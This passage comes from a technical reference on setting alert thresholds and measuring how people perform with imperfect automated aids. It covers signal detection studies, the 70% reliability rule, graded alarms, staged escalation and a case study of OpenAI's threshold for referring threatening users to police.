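| Best possible use of the aid | About 95% | About 5% |

The aid helped, but participants would have done even better by agreeing with it every time. They moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Their cutoffs were −0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, instead of −1.19 and 1.19. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish" contingent cutoff strategy.

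The data fit equally well with another explanation, that each participant may have settled disagreements by deferring to the aid at random, some almost always and others almost never. Bartlett and McCarley consider the sluggish strategy more plausible because it implies that people share a common tendency. A person with a sluggish cutoff overrides the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while a person who defers at random is just as likely to override it when they are guessing.

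Two of the experiments also told participants how strong the aid's evidence was. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better with these strength ratings than without them, even when they scored points for correct answers. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), Bartlett presented the aid's evidence in several formats, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used the aid inefficiently with all of them. In theory, this information should help a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

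More realistic tasks give similar or worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with a 93% reliable aid. They performed about as well as they would have by deferring to the aid half the time, whatever its answer. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people judged pairs of faces with help from face recognition software. The assisted participants consistently did worse than the software alone. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) found that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people and aids did, so people may find it easier to use advice from other people.

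People fall furthest short of the best possible performance when they use the most reliable aids. Bartlett's thesis compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People came closer to the best possible result as the aid got worse, but only because the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied both task difficulty and the aid's reliability in an experiment with 127 people. Performance was furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

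The contingent cutoff model, in which a person uses one cutoff when the aid alerts and another when it doesn't, helps explain both findings. If the aid is equally accurate on events and non-events, the right distance between the two cutoffs is 2 × ln[R / (1 − R)] / d_H, where R is the aid's reliability and d_H is the person's own sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell events from non-events without the aid.

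| Aid's reliability | Right distance in an easier task (d_H = 2) | Right distance in a harder task (d_H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 96% | 3.2 | 6.4 |

A good aid requires a large adjustment, and a hard task doubles it here because the person's own evidence should carry less weight. If people's adjustments grow more slowly than these figures, they will fall furthest short when the aid could help most. Improving a tool may therefore improve joint performance less than the tool's own results suggest.

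These experiments also offer a rough way to forecast joint performance before any trial with users. In the dot experiments, joint d′ was close to what it would be if people deferred to the aid with a probability equal to its reliability, R:

joint sensitivity ≈ R × tool's sensitivity + (1 − R) × person's sensitivity

The joint false alarm rate is calculated in the same way. For the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 in the running example, who sees every case, this method gives a net benefit of about 219 at c = 0.35. Replacing R with 50%, as the baggage results suggest, gives 191. Both are well above the reviewer's net benefit without the tool (155) but below that of the tool alone (226). Participants in the dot experiments saw equal numbers of the two kinds of image, so forecasts for rare events are much less certain.

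### One tool at two thresholds

Researchers usually test people with a tool at a single threshold, but *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two. Six radiologists in Japan read chest X-rays from 375 patients, first alone and then with software set to either a lenient or a strict threshold. A month later, they repeated the process with the other threshold. The results below are for nodules, masses and other opacities in the lungs.

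| | Lenient: sensitivity | Lenient: specificity | Strict: sensitivity | Strict: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 97.1% | 39.0% | 92.8% | 54.7% |
| Radiologists before seeing its output | 88.7% | 54.8% | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| Radiologists with the software | 92.0% | 52.3% | 91.1% | 57.3% |

Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the strict threshold gave higher specificity (57.3% against 52.3%) without a significant loss of sensitivity. But the radiologists' specificity was already 4.3 percentage points higher in the strict sessions before they saw the software's output, which accounts for most of the difference. After seeing the output, they lost 2.5 points of specificity with the lenient threshold and 1.8 with the strict one, and gained 3.2 points of sensitivity with both. The strict threshold cut the software's false alert rate from 61% to 45%, but it probably changed the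 radiologists' false alarm rate by less than one point.

The radiologists also got less from the software than they could have. Based on the rates in the table, d′ was about 1.6 for the software, between 1.3 and 1.4 for the radiologists alone, and about 1.5 for the two together. Agreeing with the software every time would have given the radiologists a d′ of about 1.6. Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives a maximum of about 1.9 if the radiologists and the software had independent information, but the real maximum is lower because both examined the same X-rays. Some of the improvement over unaided reading may come from looking at each image a second time.

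### Drawing a joint performance curve from measured data

A joint performance curve is like an ROC curve, except that each point is based on what people did instead of what the tool did. A team can draw one without assuming bell curves or any model of how people decide. Asking users to pick the threshold is not a good substitute. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they would need is hard to collect.

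1. Choose at least three thresholds, including the strictest and the most lenient that the team would consider, and a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Record which cases people act on at each threshold, after they have had time to learn how often the alerts are right. Measure their unaided performance in every session too, so that differences between sessions don't look like effects of the threshold.
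3. At each threshold, sort the cases into true alerts, misses, false alerts and correct silences, and calculate the share of each group that people acted on. If they see only flagged cases, the shares for misses and correct silences are zero.
4. Multiply each share by the number of such cases expected in normal use. This corrects the totals if the test contained too many events, but it does not correct people's behaviour. If most alerts in the test were true, people probably trusted them more than they would in service.
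5. Plot the share of events acted on against the share of non-events acted on, with one point for each threshold. Add the tool's own ROC curve and a point for people without the tool. A joint point above the tool's curve means that people are adding information rather than only changing the balance between misses and false alarms.
6. Calculate the net benefit of each point, using the agreed cost ratio.

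The table works through steps 3, 4 and 6 with invented response rates for the running example.

| Threshold c | True alerts acted on | Misses found anyway | False alerts acted on | Correct silences acted on | Events acted on | False actions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 5% | 15% | 1% | 222 | 309 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 25% | 1% | 234 | 250 | 213 |
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 40% | 1% | 200 | 181 | 185 |

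For this team, c = 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. The tool flags 60 fewer events than at c = 0, but people act on 12 more. They also take 59 fewer false actions and have half as many alerts to answer.

The team can add a second plot with staff time on the horizontal axis, so that a manager can see what an extra hour of checking would achieve. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) has a similar plot from a simulation. It shows joint performance against the share of cases that people review and marks the best result for each amount of review.

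To estimate a threshold between two measured ones, the team should interpolate the four response shares and recalculate the totals from them, rather than interpolate the totals directly, because the number of alerts changes steeply with the threshold. Estimates outside the measured range are much riskier, because the measured points don't show where people with all-or-nothing responses will stop answering alerts.

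## The lowest reliability at which an alert is worth using

Even the best threshold on a joint performance curve may leave people no better off than they were without the tool. Answering alerts takes attention away from other work, and people often give poor alerts too much weight. In theory, a person who knows how little an alert is worth can ignore it and be no worse off, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on a bad aid even when they would do better without it.

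Researchers have looked for the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75%, but designers most often encounter a figure of 70%.

### Where the 70% rule comes from

The rule comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*. They collected 35 comparisons between people who worked with an imperfect aid and people who did the same task without one. According to Rein and colleagues, who later repeated the analysis for the FAA, participants in every study could see the raw data and knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes.

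Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison a score of 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the aid was significantly better or worse than another aid that already differed from working unaided. The best-fitting line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

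Sources disagree about how many studies supplied the 35 comparisons. Rein and colleagues say 16, although the studies they list as kept or dropped add up to 17. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, say 22. Whichever count is right, many comparisons share a study with others, so they are not independent and the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

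The scoring also loses information. A large benefit in a small experiment may not reach significance and so scores 0, while a trivial benefit in a large experiment can score 1. Rein and colleagues replaced the scores with effect sizes:

effect size = (average performance with the aid − average performance without it) / standard deviation

They also applied stricter rules about which studies to include. They kept only nine of the original studies, mostly because the others had no comparable unaided condition, and added three. This gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the best-fitting line was

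effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 72%. The data therefore do not rule out a limit below 50%, the reliability of a coin toss when half of the cases are events. Excluding two extreme results from one visual search experiment lowers the crossing point to 62%.

Reliability explained 24% of the variation in effect sizes, and 13% when the two extreme results were excluded. For aids that were 64–67% reliable, the effects ranged from −0.78, a substantial harm, to 3.23, a very large benefit.

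The other measures predicted even less. Neither sensitivity nor PPV had a statistically reliable relationship with the benefit (the correlation was 0.18 for both). Aids with higher false alert rates seemed to help less, but the correlation changed from −0.41 to +0.42 when Rein and colleagues removed four influential results. The studies covered tasks as different as driving, baggage screening and flying, and differences between tasks could easily hide the effect of any one measure. These results therefore don't show that false alerts are harmless or that PPV is unimportant.

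The crossover also depends heavily on one research group. All nine negative effects came from two of its studies, the gauge experiment described earlier and one in which pilots and students operated simulated unmanned aircraft. Only four of the nine were statistically significant, and two of the nine came from an aid that was 80% reliable. In the other ten studies, no aid made people perform worse on average, so there was no crossover.

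### Experiments that put the limit elsewhere

In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues asked people to identify types of vehicle with aids that were 90%, 70% or 50% reliable. The 90% aid made them significantly faster and reduced their workload. The 70% aid also helped, but the 50% aid hampered them slightly, though not significantly. Xu and colleagues put the break-even point at around 55% reliability. However, the aids changed how fast people worked without making their answers more accurate overall, so the 55% figure does not show how reliable an aid must be to improve detection.

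Onnasch and colleagues tested alarms that missed some events but never gave a false alert. Sixty-five engineering students steered a cursor, managed fuel levels and watched four engine gauges for malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that signalled between 69% and 94% of the malfunctions.

Every group with an alarm detected more malfunctions than the group without one, so even the 69% alarm improved detection. But students with that alarm spent about as much time looking at the gauges as those without one. Students with the two best alarms looked at the gauges less and spent more time on the steering task.

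Onnasch and colleagues conclude that an alarm takes disproportionate effort to use when its reliability is below a level somewhere between 69% and 75%. As further evidence, they cite a relative decline in steering in the group with the 69% alarm, which started out steering better than the others but got worse while the others improved. By the last block, however, all five groups steered about equally well, so the evidence that such an alarm diverts attention is stronger than the evidence that it harms performance.

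Onnasch and colleagues use "reliability" for the share of malfunctions that set off the alarm, which is called sensitivity in this reference, so this result also does not confirm the 70% rule. Their worst alarm had a sensitivity of 69% but a PPV of 100%, and its reliability would be far higher than 69% if correct silences counted.

Aids that are right less than 70% of the time can also help if there are more than two possible answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 110 people judged which of four colours was most common among moving dots, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. An AI that was right 66% of the time raised its users' accuracy from 57% to 67%, even though its confidence ratings gave no information about whether it was right. Another AI was right only 55% of the time but was almost always more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. It raised its users' accuracy from 57%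 to 78%, because they could use its confidence to tell which answers to accept.

The FAA tried to find this minimum for air traffic controllers by experiment. Rein and colleagues had warned that even an aid that was 80% or 90% reliable might worsen the performance of experienced controllers, who already do well without one. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues planned to vary the reliability of the conflict probe while eight controllers handled simulated traffic (*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, 2016). A setup error kept the main settings the same in every run, so the experiment could not find the minimum. The controllers did, however, work with alerts that were less reliable than those of the system in service.

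Controllers used the alerts anyway when they appeared on the main radar display. They corrected their own poor altitude instructions to aircraft in less than half the time they took without alerts on that display. But observers noticed some loss of awareness, because controllers reacted to alerts instead of searching for conflicts themselves.

In the older version of the probe, the main display also showed yellow alerts for less certain conflicts, and controllers found these distracting. When an improved version showed only the red alerts, they reported no nuisance alerts. A team may therefore be able to make an unpopular tool acceptable by showing fewer kinds of alert, without changing the underlying model.

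### Why no single percentage can be right

Reliability combines misses and false alerts into one figure, and when events are rare, that figure mostly reflects how often the tool does not alert. The table compares four tools in the running example, one of which never alerts. Each of the other three uses its own best threshold, assuming one miss is as bad as 12 false alerts.

| Tool | Events caught | False alerts | PPV | Reliability | Net benefit per 10,000 cases |
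|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts | 0 | 0 | – | 96.0% | 0 |
| d′ of 0.5 | 51 | 489 | 9% | 91.6% | 10 |
| d′ of 1 | 169 | 1,118 | 13% | 86.5% | 76 |
| d′ of 2 | 297 | 855 | 26% | 90.4% | 226 |

Reliability is a poor basis for choosing between these four tools. All of them have a reliability well above 70%, but the most reliable one never alerts and so has no value, and the best tool is less reliable than one that catches only 51 of the 400 events.

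The same problem affects the experiments behind the 70% rule. Two of the aids in the FAA analysis were 95% reliable. One caught 95% of events, and 66% of its alerts were true. The other caught only 40% of events, and 40% of its alerts were true. The rates for the second aid imply that about 5% of cases were events, so it would have been about as reliable if it had never alerted. The effect sizes were around 6 for the first aid and 0.5 for the second. The tasks also differed, but a reliability of 95% clearly describes very different tools. Reliability also depends on which correct silences are counted, as with the conflict probe, where the figure could be 96% or 19%.

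The same tool can be worth using or not, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If a miss were as bad as 24 false alerts instead of 12, the best threshold for the tool with a d′ of 0.5 would be c = 0. Its reliability would fall to 60%, but its net benefit would rise from 10 to 79. If a miss were only as bad as 3 false alerts, the tool would have practically no value at any threshold, and it would be best to turn it off.

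**How well people do alone** matters because an aid must add to what they already know. In the gauge experiment, the aids that were 60% reliable had less than half the d′ of people working alone, so they had little to offer, and they harmed performance. In the dot experiments described earlier, where people found the task harder, another 60%-reliable aid neither helped nor harmed. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of people sorting shapes into categories, found that aids clearly helped when the task was difficult. A tool may therefore help a trainee even if it is useless to a specialist.

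**Workload and access to the raw data** affect how much harm a wrong alert does, as the contrast between the air traffic controllers and the students with the gauge suggests. The 70% rule comes entirely from studies in which people could see the raw data, so it doesn't cover tools that act as a filter, such as face searches.

**How much the person's information overlaps with the tool's** can turn a helpful aid into a harmful one. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the effect of an aid as the difference between two quantities:

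gain from the aid = value of its new information − loss from misusing it

In this model, people treat the aid's advice as independent evidence when it is partly based on facts they already know. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia from an X-ray may become too certain when software that examined the same X-ray agrees, because the doctor has counted the same evidence twice.

In this model, person and aid each estimate a quantity, and the overlap λ is the share of the aid's information that the person already has. The equations imply that the aid improves the person's estimate only if

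precision of the aid > (2λ − 1) × precision of the person's own judgement

where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If λ is 50% or less, there is no minimum, and even a very weak aid helps a little. With an overlap of 75%, the aid must be at least half as precise as the person, and with an overlap of 90% it must be at least 80% as precise. The exact figures would differ for a yes-or-no alert, and for people who partly allow for the overlap. But the model explains why two aids with the same accuracy can have opposite effects, and why a test of the tool alone can't predict which it will be.

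### A net benefit test for using a tool at all

A better test is how much more net benefit people can achieve with the tool than without it, after subtracting the cost of running it.

If nobody would examine the cases without the tool, the alternative to using it is to do nothing, which has a net benefit of zero. (If a miss were more than 24 times as bad as a false alert, acting on every case would be better than doing nothing, and the tool would have to do better than that.) If staff act on every alert and the cost ratio is 12, tools with a d′ of 0.5, 1 and 2 are worth about 10, 76 and 226 net true alerts per 10,000 cases.

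The weakest tool can achieve at most 10 on its own, whatever the threshold. If that isn't enough to justify it, the team needs a better model, more informative data or a different use for the tool.

A month of data may not be enough to show that a net benefit of 10 is above zero. With 400 events, chance alone would make the weakest tool's measured net benefit vary by about 14 in either direction. The best tool's would vary by about 18, which hardly matters when the estimate is 226.

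### When people would otherwise examine the cases themselves

If staff already examine every case, the tool has to improve on their results. The reviewer from the previous section has a d′ of 1.5 and, working alone, a net benefit of 155. The next table shows the most this reviewer could achieve by examining every case with each tool's help, assuming the tool provides independent information and the reviewer gives its output exactly the right weight.

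| Tool's d′ | Tool alone | Reviewer with the tool | Gain over the reviewer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 163 | 8 |
| 1 | 76 | 186 | 31 |
| 2 | 226 | 258 | 103 |

The tool with a d′ of 1 does much worse than the reviewer but still improves the reviewer's results, so a tool doesn't have to outperform people to be useful. The weakest tool can add at most 8 to the net benefit, and only if the reviewer uses it perfectly. If the reviewer adjusts twice as much as they should after each of its outputs, the gain disappears. If they adjust three times as much as they should, the net benefit falls to about 135, well below what they would achieve alone. This is a realistic danger because people can trust poor aids too much, as Meyer and Kuchar describe.

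People also underuse good tools, as they did in the experiment in *Leaving money on the table*, so a team should use measured or forecast joint performance for this test, not the theoretical maximum. For the tool with a d′ of 2, the rough forecasts in the previous section put the net benefit between 191 and 219. Both figures are well above 155, so the tool passes even if people use it inefficiently.

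A tool that has no value alone can be very useful in combination with other evidence. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a risk of only 6.5%, but if both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the risk is 83%. If treatment were justified only above a risk of 50%, a flag from the AI alone would never justify treatment, and neither would a flag from the doctor alone, so a team that tested the AI alone would reject it. Used together, the doctor and the AI would identify about half of the patients with the disease.

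### When a weak tool saves time

Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid with low discriminability may still be worth having if it makes the task easier. They add that designers should be able to specify this benefit clearly, and net benefit is one way to do so.

If the tool with a d′ of 0.5 runs at c = 0 and the reviewer examines only the cases it flags, about 4,100 out of 10,000, the net benefit is about 115. If the reviewer previously examined all 10,000 cases, the net benefit was 155, so the tool has reduced it but saved more than half of the work. If the reviewer only had time for 4,100 cases and picked them at random, the net benefit was about 63, so the tool has almost doubled it.

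The same tool, with the same threshold and reviewer, lowers the results in one situation and raises them in the other. The weakest tool is a poor basis for automatic action and adds almost nothing to a careful review of every case. It can still help an overstretched team decide which cases to look at first.

A somewhat better tool can save time without losing accuracy. With a d′ of 1 and a lenient threshold of c = −0.5, the tool flags about 5,100 cases. A reviewer who examines only those cases achieves a net benefit of about 171, compared with 155 from examining every case unaided. The unflagged cases contain so few events that the absence of an alert is useful evidence that a case has none.

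### Subtracting the running costs

Net benefit already accounts for false alerts, but it leaves out what the organisation pays to keep the tool working, including licences, maintenance, training and regular checks of the threshold. To subtract these costs, the team has to express them in the same unit as net benefit, which is events found.

Suppose the only harm from a false alert is the 20 minutes of staff time it takes to check. If finding one event is worth checking 12 false alerts, it is worth four hours of staff time. A tool that takes 60 hours a month to maintain and monitor must then find the equivalent of 15 events a month to justify that time.

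The three tools have net benefits of −5, 61 and 211 when staff act on every alert and would otherwise do nothing. These fall to −7, 16 and 88 when the reviewer examines every case and uses the tools perfectly. The weakest tool has a negative net benefit in both arrangements, but it still adds a net benefit of about 37 when used to choose 4,100 cases for a reviewer with limited time.

Some of the work of running a tool doesn't depend on the number of cases, so a tool can be worthwhile at a large site and not at a small one. With 2,000 cases a month instead of 10,000, the tool with a d′ of 1 would have a net benefit of about 15 when it works alone, and the same 60 hours of maintenance would cancel that out. A minimum reliability stated as a percentage wouldn't reflect this difference, because it would be the same at both sites.

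### When 70% is still a useful warning

The 70% rule is a reasonable way to identify aids that are too weak for people busy with several tasks. When half of all cases are events and the two kinds of error are equally common, a reliability of 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. Most aids below that level are weak, and busy people have little attention to spare for separating good alerts from bad ones. The negative results in the FAA analysis came from work with several tasks. The students with the 69% alarm also had to keep watching the gauges, which is consistent with a poor aid taking up attention.

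In such settings, a team whose tool scores below about 70% should assume that it won't help unless a trial with users shows otherwise. A tool with a higher score should still go through a trial, because the unmanned aircraft study found slightly negative effects at 80%, and testers can raise the score by including easy cases.

For rare events, reliability isn't useful even as a warning. A quicker check is to calculate d′ for the tool and the people who will use it, on the same cases. If the tool's d′ is half of theirs or less, as it was in the gauge experiment, the tool can add very little to their judgement and may mislead them. It would then need to save them a lot of time to be worth using.

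## Using more than one threshold

A tool that is too weak to act on may still help sort cases, but a single threshold sorts them into only two groups. With the threshold at c = 0, the example tool gives the same alert whether a case barely reaches the threshold or far exceeds it. The table splits the month's 10,000 cases by score.

| Score | Events | Non-events | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|
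| Below 0 | 63 | 8,077 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 60 | 882 | 6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 77 | 423 | 15% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 77 | 158 | 33% |
| 1.5 or above | 123 | 60 | 67% |

With the threshold at c = 0, a nurse who receives an alert knows only that 18% of alerts are true, although the score would show whether the risk was closer to 6% or 67%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 hides differences among the cases that trigger no alert instead. Most of these have a risk below 1%, but some have a risk of about one in three.

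Extra thresholds preserve more information about how likely the event is. The tool can show people that likelihood. It can act alone on clear cases and send people the uncertain ones. Or it can start a series of steps, each of which requires stronger evidence than the one before.

### Alerts that show how likely the event is

A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, has at least two thresholds. The example tool could show a yellow warning for scores from 0 to 1.5 and a red alarm above that. About 13% of the warnings and 67% of the alarms would be true.

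Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea on people whose main task was tracking. They also had to judge from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers found that such systems can improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alerts can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the load on it.

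A later experiment at the Technical University of Berlin compared alarm systems with different numbers of stages. Students calculated orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked a container of product every six seconds. They had to decide whether to repair each container but could not inspect it themselves. In the main block, 30 of the 100 containers were faulty. All four alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7 and differed only in their thresholds.

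The researchers ranked the 59 participants by their results. In the table, a low rank for misses means few misses, and a high rank for joint d′ means good discrimination.

| Alarm system | Share of alerts that were true | Average rank for joint misses | Average rank for joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, two states | 43% | 34.7 | 13.7 |
| Three stages | 29% of warnings, 88% of alarms | 39.9 | 23.0 |
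| Four stages | 18% of low warnings, 50% of high warnings, 88% of alarms | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Strict, two states | 69% | 14.0 | 51.6 |

The strict alarm did significantly better than each of the others on both measures. Its users also made the fewest false alarms, though these differences were not quite significant (p = 0.058). Everyone with the strict alarm made the same number of errors, evidently because they all followed it exactly. Its PPV and d′ imply that each user made 8 misses and 10 false alarms.

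On its own, the lenient alarm would have missed only one or two of the 30 faults. But most of its users matched their response rate to the share of alerts that were true, so they ignored many true alerts along with the false ones and missed more faults than users of the strict alarm did.

The four-stage alarm gave a higher joint d′ than the lenient one but did not significantly reduce misses. Ten of its 14 users ignored most of the low warnings, and at least half acted on nearly all of the high ones, so many of them used it like a strict two-state alarm. The extra stages therefore improved on the lenient alarm without removing any of its alerts, but had no advantage over raising the threshold.

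A warning that most people ignore does little for safety, although a designer might still prefer four stages because a strict alarm that misses about a quarter of the faults is hard to defend after an accident.

The scoring also favoured the strict alarm. It penalised misses and false alarms equally, so the best policy was to act only if a fault was more likely than not. Under that policy, a perfect user of the four-stage alarm could only match the strict alarm, and users of the lenient alarm would have done best to ignore it. The lenient threshold would have been about right if a miss had been penalised as heavily as 12 false alarms. With those penalties, ignoring the low warnings would have been a mistake, since 18% of them were true.

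A strict alarm can also harm performance when people can check for themselves. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment with simulated unmanned aircraft in which one alarm was only 60% reliable because it missed events. People who used it watched the task it covered more closely than people with no alarm did, yet performed worse at that task.

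Other experiments found little or no benefit from grading. Wickens and Colcombe varied both the threshold and the number of alert levels in their work with student pilots, and the extra levels did not help. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, used the random-dot task described earlier and displayed the strength of the aid's evidence in five formats. People did about equally well with all of them.

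This result suggests that redesigning the display will not make people use a graded alert well. It is weaker evidence against grading itself, because every format showed in some way how strong the evidence was. The tasks also differed. People judging dots could see the evidence and had nothing else to do, while the Berlin students had to rely on the alarm alone and had a second task to finish.

Grading may even do harm. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched X-ray images of bags with an aid that gave either two messages or four. When the aid was 90% reliable, joint d′ was 1.87 with four messages, compared with about 2.8 with two and 2.56 for the aid alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, the differences between the two versions could be due to chance. Each reliability group had only six people, and at 90% reliability the aid gave an intermediate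 message for only about 16% of images, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

On this evidence, an extra stage is most likely to be useful if it calls for a different response. For example, a yellow warning could mean "look at this patient on your next round" and a red alarm could mean "go now". If staff would respond to both the same way, or ignore the yellow one, a single well-chosen threshold is simpler.

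### Automatic decisions with human review in between

Thresholds can also determine which cases people see. Suppose the example tool triggers an action automatically at scores of 1.5 or above, sends cases between 0 and 1.5 to a reviewer, and raises no alert below 0.

| Score | Response | Cases | Events | Non-events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or above | Automatic action | 183 | 123 | 60 |
| 0 to 1.5 | Human review | 1,677 | 214 | 1,463 |
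| Below 0 | None | 8,140 | 63 | 8,077 |

Reviewers would receive 56 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take almost 19 hours, and the nurses in the example have five. The automatic action removes only 183 of the 1,860 reviews that c = 0 would otherwise require, because the lower threshold determines most of the workload.

The careful team described earlier acts on 90% of the events it reviews and 30% of the non-events. If it reviews every alert at c = 0, its net benefit is 265 per 10,000 cases. Acting automatically on the top scores raises the net benefit to 274. This catches the 12 events that the team would have wrongly dismissed, but it also adds 42 false actions.

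The gain is larger when staff are short of time. A team that can review only 450 cases a month, and must review every alert, needs a threshold of about 0.95 and achieves a net benefit of 180. If the tool handles cases scoring 1.5 or above without review, the team can use its 450 reviews on cases scoring from 0.74 up to 1.5, and the net benefit rises to 216.

The upper threshold depends on how often reviewers are wrong. If review time costs nothing, automatic action is better than review when the likelihood ratio exceeds

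β for automatic action = β* × (share of false alerts dismissed / share of true alerts dismissed)

For the careful team this is 2 × 0.7 / 0.1 = 14, which puts the upper threshold at c = 1.32. If reviewers never dismissed a true alert, automatic action would be worthwhile only to save time. The formula also assumes that a false action does the same harm whether or not a person approved it. A third of the automatic actions in the example are false, which might be tolerable for an extra blood test but not for a risky treatment.

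*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* uses a simulation to map accuracy against review effort for different pairs of thresholds. The simulation combines 30 lower thresholds, from 1% to 50% predicted risk, with 30 upper ones, from 50% to 99%. It tests each of the 900 pairs 100 times on 10,000 cases.

When the simulated scores clustered equally near 0 and near 1, the best F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93, and further review brought diminishing gains. PPV rose steeply with a little review and then levelled off, while sensitivity improved more gradually. In a real system that matches duplicate records, F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed, because the system classified most pairs with very high confidence.

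These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The records also weren't labeled with the correct answers, so the real system's F1 was estimated from the system's own probabilities, and an overconfident system would get an excellent result too.

The grid may also leave out the best thresholds for rare events. A perfect reviewer prevents whichever error the tool would have made. If both errors are equally bad, the value of reviewing a case with risk r is therefore the smaller of r and 1 − r, which peaks at a risk of 50%. If a miss is as bad as 12 false actions, the value is the smaller of r and (1 − r) / 12, which peaks at 7.7%. With 450 perfect reviews a month in the running example, the best band runs from a risk of about 7% to 13%. The framework's grid leaves out this band because its upper thresholds start at 50%.

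Using that band would mean about 750 automatic actions a month, two thirds of them false. Few organisations would accept this, probably because they consider an unreviewed false action worse than a false alert that someone checks. An organisation should therefore estimate the harm from an unreviewed false action separately before choosing the upper threshold.

### Escalation in stages

When a mistaken response could do serious harm, an organisation can require a case to pass several checks first. At Kaiser Permanente, for example, remote nurses review alerts before contacting a hospital. The next table adds two human stages to the example tool at c = 0. A reviewer passes on 90% of events and 30% of non-events, and an investigator then passes on 90% of the remaining events and 10% of the remaining non-events.

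| Stage | Events remaining | Non-events remaining | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 400 | 9,600 | 4% |
| After the tool | 337 | 1,523 | 18% |
| After the reviewer | 303 | 457 | 40% |
| After the investigator | 273 | 46 | 86% |

Each stage should have its own threshold probability, based on the harm the next step would do if the flagged case were not an event. The first threshold can be low because a wrong flag leads only to a short check. It also needs to be low because events the tool doesn't flag never reach the later stages.

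These figures assume that each stage adds new information. If the investigator only rereads the reviewer's material, more than 46 non-events will probably get through.

### How OpenAI decides when to tell the police

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escalates in stages when a user appears to be planning violence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account about eight months earlier without referring it to the police.

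Gizmodo had described the process before the attack. Software flagged conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others, and a human reviewer could report the user if the threat was imminent.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected this account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. The chats described scenarios of gun violence, and employees had considered alerting the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (Canadian Press, 2026).

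This decision depended on the threshold for referral. A more lenient automated threshold would not have changed the decision, because the software had already flagged the account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made that threshold more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

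She said the changes were made in the "past several months", so at least some of them probably came before the attack, but OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the attack. An organisation that lowers a threshold should also apply the new one to recent cases that did not meet the old one.

After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had not caught. The company promised to improve that system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and periodically review its automated thresholds.

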